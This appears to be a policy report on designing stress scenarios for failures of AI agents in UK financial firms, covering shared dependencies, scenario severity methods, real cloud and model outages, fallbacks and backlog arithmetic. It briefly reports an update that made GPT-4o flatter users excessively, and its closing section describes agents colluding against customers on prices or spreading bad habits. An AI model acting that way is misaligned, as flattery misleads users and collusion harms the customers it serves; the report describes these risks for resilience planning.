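Engineers call the failure of several systems through a shared component a common-cause failure. A small calculation shows why it deserves so much attention. Suppose that ten firms use agents, and each firm's agents have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more firms fail in the same year is

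P(5 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of ten. Almost all of the total comes from the first term, 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵. The answer is about 2.4 in 100 million, or one year in 41 million. Even that overstates the danger, since it includes years in which the five failures fall in different months.

If six of the ten firms share a model that has a 0.5% chance of failing in a year and taking all six down with it, the chance of five or more failures rises to about 0.5%, or one year in 200. That is roughly 200,000 times as likely as if the firms failed independently. Even if the model failed one-tenth as often, the joint failure would still be about 20,000 times as likely.

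Each of the six firms can still have the same 1% chance of failure a year if about half of that risk now comes from the shared model and half from its own faults. If a regulator asked all ten firms how often they expected their agents to fail, their answers would be the same in both cases. The average number of failures a year would also be the same, at 0.1. The regulator could see the difference only by mapping what the firms share.

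Hidden sharing badly distorts this calculation. If the designer counts only four firms as users of the model because the other two buy it through a reseller, a model failure will seem to cause the disaster only if one more firm fails independently. These two errors in the map reduce the estimated probability to about 0.03%, or one year in 3,400, making the disaster look 17 times less likely than it is.

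Back-ups help a great deal if firms do not share those too. If each of the six firms has a separate back-up that works nine times in ten, at least five of the six would go down together in about one model failure in 18,000. If all six rely on one equally reliable back-up, they would go down together in one model failure in ten.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has enough years of experience with agents to measure the real ones. The calculation is more useful for deciding which columns of the map to check first than for forecasting.

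### What the 2026 survey found

The best evidence on the dependencies British financial firms share comes from the survey that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. It asked firms which AI systems they ran, how important these were, who supplied them and which risks concerned them most. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents.

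Of those 105, 80% had agents in use and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year. The survey sorted agents by how much they could do alone, and one firm could report several kinds. Among the firms, 22% reported agents with conditional autonomy, which needed a person to approve certain actions, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, which could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

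Agents for office work and for writing software were the most common. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. So for now, a scenario in which agents send the wrong payments would directly affect few firms. One in which coding agents damage payment software might affect more, but a designer who looked only for agents with "payments" in their description would miss it.

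Outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems reported by UK financial firms in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems the firms rated as highly important, the share rose more sharply, from 35% to 53%, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Important systems were therefore clearly more likely than others to come from outside suppliers in 2026, though there had been little difference in 2024. The regulators cautioned that different firms answered in different years, so some of the change may come from the sample.

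According to DIGIT, the three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. The closest comparable figure for 2024 was 73%, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services*. The top three model providers may no longer have the 44% share that firms reported in 2024, because firms now buy a larger share of their AI systems from outside suppliers. A share of relationships also doesn't measure how many firms one failure would stop, because a firm with five small contracts counts five times as much as one that runs everything through a single contract.

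The ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of the respondents had ten or fewer. An authority could therefore map a large share of these systems by starting with those ten firms, although a smaller firm may be the only one that performs some vital task.

Wraight's figures on what firms know about their AI systems are more worrying. Of the respondents, 77% claimed deep knowledge of systems they had built themselves, but only 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers. For those systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Many of these firms could presumably name the model they use, but the arithmetic depends on its version, its cloud region and what their supplier would switch to, which are harder to name.

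### Who can demand the data

The Bank of England's cyber and operational tests are voluntary, so their designers have to rely on firms' goodwill to get answers. British regulators can set rules for the firms they supervise, and this year the critical third parties regime gave them direct authority over some of those firms' technology suppliers. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, usually after the regulators recommend it. The regulators can then impose enforceable requirements on the supplier, including running resilience tests, reporting incidents and providing information, as Thomas describes in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

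The Treasury designated the first four critical third parties in July, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

The designations meet about half of the Treasury Committee's January request, which covered the big AI companies as well as the cloud providers. They include the large cloud providers but not companies that mainly build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and in late November Wraight still listed only the original four. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects further designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). HM Treasury (2024) estimated about six months from a recommendation to a decision, so a model company that the regulators recommended this December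 would probably come under the regime in mid-2027.

The cloud companies also host other companies' models, which gives regulators an indirect but incomplete view of AI. In the invented map, Bank B knows that it buys from vendor P, and the cloud company knows that P rents computers from it. Only P can connect these two facts, and P is a small company that the Treasury is unlikely to designate. The regulators can press Bank B to ask P, since the regime leaves firms responsible for checking their own suppliers, but they then depend on P's willingness to answer.

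The European Union has its own version under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Its regulators designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, including London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The group sells market data as well as running an exchange, so the European list covers data feeds, which the four British designations largely leave out. The Bank and the FCA have so far relied more on cooperation when dealing with model providers. Breeden told MPs that the two regulators' AI Consortium, a forum for public bodies and private companies, was studying concentration among these providers.

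None of this covers Hospital E. The British regime covers risks that services pose to the financial sector, so the Bank could learn that a cloud region supports forty banks without learning that it also supports the local emergency department. To find such overlaps, health authorities would have to collect the same columns in the same format, and someone would have to combine the two maps.

An organisation can check part of its row on its own by cutting off the model in a copy of its systems for an hour and noting what stops working. This often reveals dependencies that nobody wrote down. The organisation still has to ask each supplier whether its emergency arrangements rely on the same cloud, because the trial will not show that.

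## Setting how severe and how plausible the scenario is

Once a map of dependencies shows which components could take down many agents together, the designer has to decide how bad the failure should be. Supervisors usually ask for a scenario that is "severe but plausible", meaning bad enough to force firms to react and believable enough that their boards act on the result. There is no agreed number for either severity or plausibility. The IMF's version was "exceptional but plausible", and *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis* (Breuer, Jandacka and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that it had no clear definition.

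Supervisors start from past crises and go somewhat beyond them. The Bank of England's *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario* (2023) shows how its staff did this for the first such exercise. They used a rise in ten-year British government bond yields about 90% as severe as the one in autumn 2022, when pension funds had to sell bonds in a hurry. They added a corporate bond shock taken from March 2020, when investors rushed for cash. The two shocks had not occurred together before. The staff also made the shock faster, so that government bond yields rose more on the first day than on any day since 2001. A designer of an agent scenario could do the same by setting a familiar kind of cloud outage on a payday.

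### A scenario on paper

The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) is a useful model of a finished scenario. It describes a five-year global recession in a narrative and a set of yearly figures. In the first year, political tensions break up global trade, computer parts run short and energy prices jump. UK inflation peaks at 7%. In the second year, UK output falls to 4% below its starting level, the Bank's interest rate reaches 7% and share prices are down 35%. The economy recovers slowly over the last three years, with unemployment peaking at 7.5%. The effects vary widely by sector, with technology companies losing 20% of their revenue by the second year and energy companies gaining 15%.

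The 46 participating firms received about 200 of these variable paths so that they could all calculate from the same figures. The narrative covers events that the figures leave out, such as heavy losses at a large foreign insurer and lenders discovering that some borrowers have pledged the same asset twice. Firms might well react to news like this before any price moved. The narrative also fixes some assumptions, including that governments have little room for new spending and that the pound, dollar and euro keep their values against each other. The Bank admits that it made the second assumption partly to keep the exercise manageable.

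In the narrative, other banks suspend dividends and investors ask for their money back. Copying this feature would be risky, because the exercise is supposed to discover such reactions. The opening text of a scenario about agents should probably stop at the failure and let the participants supply the reactions.

The Bank of England calls the severity of its private markets scenario a "tail-risk outcome", and its staff compared the figures with past crises and with the 2025 test of bank capital. The private credit industry's trade body, the ACC, called the scenario "deliberately very severe" in *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). Yet UK output falls by less than in the two earlier crises used for comparison, while share prices fall further and the recovery takes longer. Severity therefore depends on the variable being measured, and a designer who calls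 an agent scenario severe should say whether that refers to its length, reach or speed.

A published scenario also gives officials a benchmark for real events. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that recent moves in energy and financial markets had not reached the level of the 2025 test.

### Four ways to choose

| Method | What it needs | Where it breaks |
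|---|---|---|
| Replaying history | A record of past failures | The next failure is unlike the earlier ones |
| Expert construction | People who know the system well | The experts share a blind spot or prefer a vivid story |
| Worst-case search | Averages and correlations for every variable, and a model of losses | The data are too few or too old |
| Reverse stress test | A precise outcome that nobody could accept | The designers overlook a cause or misjudge which causes are likely |

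Most official scenarios combine historical replay with expert judgment. The Bank's 2023 scenario relied heavily on history, while experts mainly constructed the 2026 one and staff then checked it against history. A replay is easy to defend because nobody can call it impossible, but the tests before 2008 showed how often the next crisis is worse than the last. Experts can imagine something new, but they may miss a harmful scenario that is as plausible as the one they picked, or focus on one so unlikely that managers do not know whether to act on the result.

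### Searching for the worst case

In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) proposed searching for scenarios instead of picking them. The tester sets a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, and a computer searches all scenarios within that limit for the one with the largest loss.

The limit is a number called the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a scenario lies from the average, in standard deviations, which are the usual unit for how much something varies. It also takes account of how the variables normally move together. A scenario in which two things rise together, as they usually do, is closer to the average than one in which they move apart. The formula is

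d(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)]

where r is the list of values in the scenario, μ is the list of averages, and C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. The search is then

maximise L(r) over all r with d(r) ≤ k

where L(r) is the expected loss and k is the tester's limit. Raising k admits scenarios that are more severe and less plausible.

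With two variables, the distance is simple enough to work out by hand. If a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which the variables exceed their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a payment company's past outages lasted two hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour. They left an average of 10 million payments waiting, with a standard deviation of 2 million. Longer outages usually left longer queues, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two. A four-hour outage with 14 million payments waiting is two standard deviations above average on both variables, and its distance from the average is √5, or about 2.2. A four-hour outage with only 6 million waiting has a distance of √20, or about 4.5. It is twice as far from the average because long outages rarely leave short queues.

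Suppose each extra hour costs £20 million and each extra million payments costs £5 million. An expert might pick a five-hour outage with an ordinary queue of 10 million payments. That scenario costs £60 million more than an average outage and has a distance of 3.75. A search with k set at 3 finds an outage of just under five hours with almost 15 million payments waiting, which costs about £82 million more than average. The expert's scenario is less plausible and less harmful than the one the search found, because it lengthens the outage without lengthening the queue.

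Breuer and colleagues found a much larger gap in a model of a bank's €1 million in Swiss franc loans to borrowers who earned euros. A 3% fall in national output, at a distance of 5.42, lowered the expected profit only from about €16,000 to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance turned it into a loss of €98,101, more than the capital the rules required for those loans. The danger came from the exchange rate, so a tester who considered only recessions would have missed it.

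Scaling up a mild scenario to make it harsher can also miss the worst case. In the model with k at 2, the worst case for the weaker borrowers was a fall in the franc, which slightly reduced the bank's margin, but with k at 4 it was a sharp rise in the franc, which left borrowers unable to repay. Doubling the mild scenario would therefore have moved the exchange rate in the wrong direction. In the harsher case, about a third of the loss came from variables moving together, which tests of one variable at a time would not have found.

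However, the search covers only the variables in the model, and it relies on correlations in past data. If a crisis changes how the variables move together, the search will have covered the wrong region.

### Working back from a disaster

A reverse stress test swaps the two halves of the search. The tester fixes the damage and looks for the most plausible way to cause it. In *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) define the answer as the most probable scenario that takes a bank's capital below a set threshold. When the variables follow a bell curve, this amounts to

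minimise d(r) over all r with L(r) ≥ the unacceptable loss

The search found that the nearest scenario that costs the payment company an extra £82 million is at a distance of 3. Hurlin and colleagues also keep any scenario that is almost as probable, even if it involves quite different events. That seems wise, since a small error in the data could change which scenario ranks first.

*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes the largest recent trial. ECB Banking Supervision told 110 euro area banks to assume that political events had lowered their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. Each bank then had to write a scenario that would cause this drop. The banks could not count on any new government support and had to list what they would do to limit the damage.

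The supervisor based the target on past losses. Over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall among European banking sectors that lost capital in a given year was about 2.25 to 2.5 percentage points. The target also needs careful wording, because the formula in Hurlin and colleagues' paper sets the threshold at 97% of the starting ratio, while the supervisor meant a fall of three percentage points. Under the formula, a bank that starts at 15% would breach the threshold after losing only 0.45 points.

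The banks' scenarios ranged from wars and sanctions to energy shortages and cyber attacks, and some needed far larger shocks than others to reach the target. ECB Banking Supervision said that a bank that needs an extreme shock may really be safe, or its model may respond too weakly. The same doubt would apply to a hospital that reported that losing its agents could hurt it only if the outage lasted a week. The hospital might have excellent back-ups, or it might have forgotten something that depends on the agents.

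Many banks also planned the same remedies. About 59% would cut or suspend dividends, and 40% would sell loans or other assets. Such sales raise less money when many banks are selling. The exercise provides little direct evidence about technology failures, because operational disruption did not count towards the target. However, 44 banks named the loss of a supplier's services as a risk in their scenarios.

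An exploratory test only has to rank scenarios by plausibility, so it can be designed even if nobody knows how likely each one is. In *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, Grünbichler (2026) argues that only a market could establish what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and that no such market exists. Failures of AI agents raise much the same problem, but the designer can still often tell which of two routes to a disaster is easier by counting the separate things that have to go wrong in each.

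### Plausibility without a loss history

Very little data exists for calculating the Mahalanobis distance for AI agents. A scenario with seven numerical variables needs seven averages, seven standard deviations and 21 correlations, and there have been few large agent failures from which to estimate them. Providers also replace their models every few months, so an average over three years would mix several different systems. The distance still works for variables with long records, such as payment volumes and staff numbers.

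The Bank of England chose to test private markets even though they "have not been tested by a macroeconomic stress at their current size", according to its *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*. Its staff could base that scenario's severity on ordinary recessions, but failures of AI agents have no equally close precedent. The Bank will face this problem soon, because its 2027 operational test will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI models, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of such models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, but that result does not give a designer a figure to use in a scenario.

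Near misses are probably the best substitute. If a clerk notices 3,000 duplicate payments just before an agent sends them, the designer can work out what would have happened if the clerk had missed them. Near misses come from agents now in use, and they show how many safeguards stood between an error and real harm. Firms may not want to share them, so the designer might have to promise anonymity.

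Incident databases are more useful for finding kinds of failure that the experts had not thought of than for estimating how often failures happen. The OECD's monitor gathers reports of AI incidents and hazards from the news, so the number of entries per year reflects press coverage as well as failures. One OECD entry, *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026), concerns the Bank's own work on AI risks and notes that no harm had occurred.

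Model evaluations, which test a model on set tasks, produce error rates. If agents across a sector take 100,000 actions an hour and get one in a thousand wrong, staff face 100 scattered errors an hour and can probably cope. But an average rate doesn't show whether agents tend to fail together. To find out, a tester has to give the same unusual case to many firms' agents and count how many fail.

Where no measurement exists, designers can run a structured survey of experts. Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, with reasons. The organiser shares the answers without names, and the experts revise them. The organiser can also include some questions whose answers are already known. If the true figure falls outside an expert's range on half of these questions, the organiser should treat that person's other ranges as too narrow. Every estimate should carry a date and the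 version of the model it refers to, so that people can tell when it is out of date.

### What the scenario has to specify

None of these substitutes can justify one exact level of severity, so it is safer to run several. The table gives three levels for a hypothetical failure of agents that reorder medicines for hospitals.

| What to specify | Mild | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which component fails | A new release of one model | The same release | The same release and a shared stock database |
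| What the agents do wrong | Stop ordering | Order too little of some medicines | Order too little and cancel earlier orders |
| How many are affected | 5 hospitals | 40 hospitals | 150 hospitals |
| How fast it spreads | Over a day | Within an hour | Within minutes |
| How visible it is | An error message appears at once | Shortages appear after two days | Records show full shelves until the shelves are empty |
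| How long it lasts | 4 hours | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| What fallback remains | Staff order everything by phone | Staff can order only urgent medicines | Suppliers' agents run on the same model |

The ladder is meant to find the level at which the hospitals stop coping. If they manage the first level and fail at the second, the organisers can add levels in between. The organisers should also reconsider what goes wrong at each level, because the most harmful kind of failure may change, as the worst direction did in the Swiss franc loans. For example, a short failure might do most harm if the agents stop, and a long one if they keep ordering the wrong things.

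Designers who are used to older scenarios may neglect speed and visibility. Like the FPC, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has warned that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A scenario that gave only the total amount withdrawn would miss this danger, since a bank that can survive losing a tenth of its deposits over a month may not survive losing them in an hour. Low visibility adds to the harm because people start using the fallback later.

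### From missing wages back to their causes

The payment example is simple enough to run in reverse. Suppose the authorities decide that a million people must never be without their wages at the end of payday, which is the kind of limit set as an impact tolerance. Ten firms each have 400,000 wages to send between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Agents at each firm check 50,000 payments an hour, so they finish with about an hour to spare. Without the agents, staff can check 5,000 an hour.

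If the agents at n firms are down for t hours during the day, the number of unpaid wages at six o'clock is

unpaid = n × (45,000t − 50,000)

as long as t is more than about an hour. Setting this equal to one million gives all the combinations that just cause the disaster. Two firms cannot do it even if their agents are down all day. Three firms would have to lose their agents for 8.5 hours, six firms for 4.8 hours, and all ten for 3.3 hours.

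The designer then asks what could produce each combination. If the three firms use separate models, three unrelated failures would have to happen on the same payday and last nearly all of it. If six firms share a model, one failure is enough, as long as it begins by about ten past one. The provider might have a five-hour outage, or withdraw the model after finding a dangerous flaw. The model might also be down for only one hour, after which the firms spend four more checking half-finished payments before restarting. A designer who looked only at the provider's outage record would miss this last possibility. If the map shows that all ten firms log in through one identity system, a failure of that system is another possible cause, and it would need to last only a little more than three hours.

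The same arithmetic helps compare repairs. If the six firms each doubled the number of payments their staff could check, they could survive 5.4 hours without agents instead of 4.8. A back-up model running at half the normal speed would extend the limit to 8.7 hours, as long as it kept up that speed for all six firms at once.

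## When a model or cloud provider stops working

The payday calculation assumed a total outage, in which agents stop working for some hours and then come back. A provider can also fail in other ways. Its service may keep running, but slowly and with errors. A faulty update may change what the agents do without slowing them down. The provider may also permanently withdraw a model for legal, safety or commercial reasons. Each of these failures needs its own scenario, because firms notice them at different times and the harm depends on different things.

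| Failure | How firms notice | What the harm mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Total outage | Error messages within minutes | Hours without service, and the backlog afterwards |
| Slow or degraded service | More and more tasks fail or finish late | How bad the service gets before firms switch away from it |
| Faulty update | Odd results, perhaps days later | Wrong actions taken before anyone notices |
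| Withdrawal | A notice from the provider | Time needed to move, compared with the notice given |

Slow service is easy to underrate. A person whose question fails can ask again, but an agent may call its model twenty times to complete one task, and one failed call can spoil the rest. If each call fails with probability p and a task needs n calls, the chance of finishing it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 5% chance of failing and a task needs 20 calls, only 36% of tasks finish. A provider could truthfully report that it was answering 95% of requests while a firm's agents failed at most of their work. Retrying each failed call once would raise the share of finished tasks to about 95%, provided the failures were independent. If the service was overloaded, they probably wouldn't be, and the retries would add to the load. Designers of a scenario about degraded service should specify the error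 rate per call and ask each firm at what rate it would switch to a fallback, which some firms may never have decided.

### Outages since 2024

Third parties cause a third of technology failures, according to EU regulators' first annual report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (covered in Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Most such failures are small, but there are detailed public accounts of a few large ones.

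On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its security software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to delete the file by hand, one computer at a time. About 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 25 July. A stress scenario that ended when the supplier withdrew the file would have lasted 78 minutes and missed most of the six-day recovery.

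The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, which hit Lloyds among others, also continued after its original cause was fixed. According to Amazon, two automated programs that maintained the addresses of a database service in Virginia got out of sync, and one deleted an address that customers needed. Engineers restored it in under three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of its machines, and reconnecting them overwhelmed it. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and new servers did not start normally again until about 14 hours after the outage began.

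A year later, on 20 October 2026, a power failure took one zone of Google Cloud's London region offline. The incident affected 38 products and lasted seven hours and 52 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). The payments company Revolut listed 27 partly unavailable services in Singapore. An outage can affect apps abroad that rely on computers in London, according to the Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the outage began just after 7 a.m. London time, so Google's incident would have ended at about 3 p.m. Revolut's app and cards were still partly degraded at 5 p.m., according to the consultant Neely's *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (2026).

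The most instructive case may be Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026. It disrupted businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that connect customers to its email service. The fix contained a defect that made newer, more powerful servers seize up under heavy load. Microsoft had tested it only on weaker machines and found nothing wrong, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), and the fix ran without trouble for more than three months before the outage.

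Three things then coincided, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026): planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. As servers locked up, an automatic safety system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which locked up too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. When engineers restarted a server, the waiting traffic overloaded it. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because this change was months old. The company's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was among the services affected, although the defect was in the gateway and not in an AI model.

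This outage complicates the advice to judge plausibility by counting the separate things that have to go wrong. Four conditions had to coincide, which sounds unlikely, but three were routine, and Microsoft said their combination was normally harmless. A designer should count only the unusual conditions. It also helps to wait for the final report before basing a scenario on a real outage. According to Office Watch's summary of the preliminary report, Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, but in the final report five days later it attributed it to planned maintenance.

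On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update at OpenAI caused many of the processors that run its models to lose their network connection. ChatGPT and the API that other companies' software uses were slow and returned errors for much of the day. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users reported. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company began to reverse the update three days later. A record of hours lost would barely show the Claude faults or the GPT-4o problem.

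Withdrawals have so far been local. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks. In June 2025, the coding company Windsurf said it had lost nearly all its direct access to several Claude models after less than five days' notice from Anthropic. A withdrawal for safety reasons, like the precautionary shutdown that UK Finance warned about, might come without notice.

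Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the four companies that the Treasury designated as critical third parties, each had a large outage within thirteen months. Agents did little critical work at the time, so these outages are better evidence of how services break and recover than of how much harm a similar outage would do once agents are making payments.

### The Bank's cloud exercises

Two linked British exercises come closest to testing this kind of failure. In October 2026, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, through which financial firms and authorities prepare for disruption together, ran SIMEX26, a simulation of the consequences of disruption at a global cloud provider, Business Quarter reports. The previous simulation in the series dealt with a major infrastructure failure, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024).

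The other is the Bank of England's 2026 operational stress test, CORST26, which runs throughout the year and is due to produce findings in summer 2027. On its public page, the Bank describes the cloud scenario only as "aligned to SIMEX26". It also lists the aims that the FPC approved for these tests, which include finding weak points across the sector and testing how well firms can recover and limit the damage to financial stability, both alone and together. Institutions that the Bank does not regulate can join as observers and advisers, which could let a model company contribute without being tested itself.

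A firm could answer a cloud scenario thoroughly without mentioning its agents, because the same outage would stop its website and databases. With little extra work, the organisers could fill this gap by asking four more questions: which tasks the agents do, how many arrive each hour, how many staff could handle, and what happens to half-finished tasks when the model stops. A cloud outage scenario would still not test withdrawals or faulty updates. The Bank's 2027 AI scenario could cover them, and in December 2026 the authorities plan to rehearse how they would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving advanced AI, according to Business Quarter.

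### What firms can fall back on

Most plans for losing access to a model rely on switching to a second provider. Even if that provider shares no cloud or login system with the first and has enough capacity for everyone who switches, the plan can fail because agents set up for one model may not work properly with another. An agent follows written instructions, called a prompt, which staff may have spent months adjusting until one model reliably asked for approval before large refunds. Another model may respond differently to the same prompt, or fill in the payment form in a way the bank's software rejects. Records of half-finished tasks may also be stored with the provider that has failed.

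Some services have no second supplier. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that the Bank's test found wholesale payment services may not be possible to replace or move to another provider, because they are complex and tailored to their users.

Going back to an older model is the natural response to a faulty update, and OpenAI did this in April 2025. It is much less useful in a total outage, because the old version usually runs on the same provider's computers as the new one. It also becomes less useful with time. Microsoft's undo tools failed on a change just over three months old, and a firm that had rewritten its prompts and tools for the new model would have trouble going back after a similar period. The provider may also have retired the old version by then.

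A smaller model on the firm's own computers would keep working through both an outage and a withdrawal. It may be only modestly less capable, since the Bank of England's July 2026 stability report cites evidence that models anyone can download trail the most advanced ones by only four to eight months. But the larger downloadable models need expensive hardware, which would sit idle on most days. A model small enough for ordinary servers might sort customers' messages well but handle disputed payments badly. The firm has to decide in advance which tasks the small model may do, because weak models are unreliable at identifying the tasks they can't do well.

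The remaining fallback is people, who need working computers, access to the right systems and recent practice. The CrowdStrike failure disabled the computers, but a loss of practice is harder to notice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. Still, these doctors had used the AI for only a few months. A bank clerk who has not checked a payment by hand for two years may well be slower and less accurate than the firm's plan assumes, and some of the clerks in the plan will have left.

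The most robust fallback is a separate system that does less. Neely says that Monzo, a British online bank, has built a completely separate back-up bank. In its July report, the Bank asks whether authorities should expect systems critical to financial stability to have a similar "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service. For agents, this might be ordinary software that pays regular wages and bills from last month's list and leaves everything else until later. It would make some mistakes, such as paying people who had left, but staff could predict them.

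### Working through the backlog

Whatever the fallback, work will probably pile up. Suppose that agents across a sector handle 100,000 tasks an hour and staff can handle 15,000. During an outage, the backlog grows by 85,000 an hour, so after eight hours 680,000 tasks are waiting. The restored agents manage 120,000 an hour, but 100,000 new tasks still arrive every hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 20,000 an hour and takes 34 hours to clear. In general,

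hours to clear = outage hours × (arrivals − staff capacity) / (restored agent capacity − arrivals)

where the last three quantities are tasks per hour. The formula assumes that staff go back to their other work when the agents return. The table also shows what happens if they stay and help.

| Staff capacity per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Hours to clear if staff stop | Hours to clear if staff stay |
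|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 8,000 | 736,000 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| 15,000 | 680,000 | 34 | 19.4 |
| 30,000 | 560,000 | 28 | 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 320,000 | 16 | 4 |

Doubling staff capacity from 15,000 to 30,000 tasks an hour saves only six hours if staff stop when the agents return. Keeping the original staff working until the backlog clears saves more than 14. Spare agent capacity helps even more. If the restored agents could handle 140,000 tasks an hour instead of 120,000, the backlog would clear in 17 hours, even if staff stopped when the agents returned. Without the extra agent capacity, clearing it that quickly would take almost four times the original staff, if they also stopped at that point.

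The 34-hour estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agents return at full speed. At both Amazon and Microsoft, the backlog slowed the recovery. If the agents ran at half speed for their first four hours, another 160,000 tasks would pile up, and clearing everything would take 46 hours. If the agents returned at full speed but worried customers sent in 10% more tasks from the start of the outage until the backlog was gone, clearing it would take 76 hours, because the agents would work only slightly faster than new tasks arrived.

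Each customer waits less than the 34 hours it takes to clear the backlog. If staff and agents take the original 680,000 tasks in order of arrival, the longest wait is 6.8 hours. In the eight hours before the agents return, staff finish the 120,000 tasks that arrived in the first 72 minutes. A task that arrives just after those 72 minutes waits longest, until the agents return, and later tasks wait less. For a service with a deadline, such as payments due by the end of the day, the designer should compare the longest wait, rather than the 34 hours, with the impact tolerance.

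Staff can do better by taking urgent tasks first. Suppose 10,000 of the tasks arriving each hour are urgent. Staff who can handle 15,000 tasks an hour finish all the urgent ones on time, even though 680,000 other tasks are waiting. If lost skills and departures cut staff capacity to 8,000, clearing the whole backlog takes less than three hours longer, but 2,000 urgent tasks go undone every hour, and 16,000 are waiting when the agents return. A test that reported only the total backlog would miss most of the damage from lost skills.

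Deciding who goes first raises questions of fairness. After the 2024 cyber test, the FCA confirmed how its rules on treating customers fairly apply when firms prioritise transactions that matter for financial stability. Deciding also takes work, because if the agents normally do the sorting, someone else has to find the 10,000 urgent tasks among each hour's 100,000, and reading a task can take almost as long as doing it. A simple rule in ordinary software, such as putting wages and anything due today at the top, would be cruder than an agent's judgment but would still work during the outage.

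## When many agents misbehave together

Agents can keep working but do the wrong thing at many organisations at once, without producing any error messages. Staff soon notice an outage because work stops, but this kind of failure can be harder to spot. The usual term, "coordinated misbehaviour", covers three mechanisms, and a scenario written for one will miss the others.

In a parallel reaction, agents that have no contact with each other do the same thing because they share a model, training or instructions. In contagion, one agent copies another's bad habit. In collusion, agents work together towards something their users or customers do not want, such as higher prices. According to Business Quarter, the FPC's November 2026 assessment considered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions.

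| Mechanism | What links the agents | What the scenario must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel reaction | The same model, training, data or limits | What sets the agents off, what share of them respond, in which direction, and how much each can do before a person must approve |
| Contagion | Work, messages or memory that they can all read | Who sees whose work, how the system labels it, how many agents start, and whether anyone can warn the rest |
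| Collusion | Repeated dealings in which each sees the others' prices | The number of sellers, the competitive price, how long prices have been above it, and what would bring them down |

An attacker could set off any of the three, but none of them needs one.

### Reacting alike without contact

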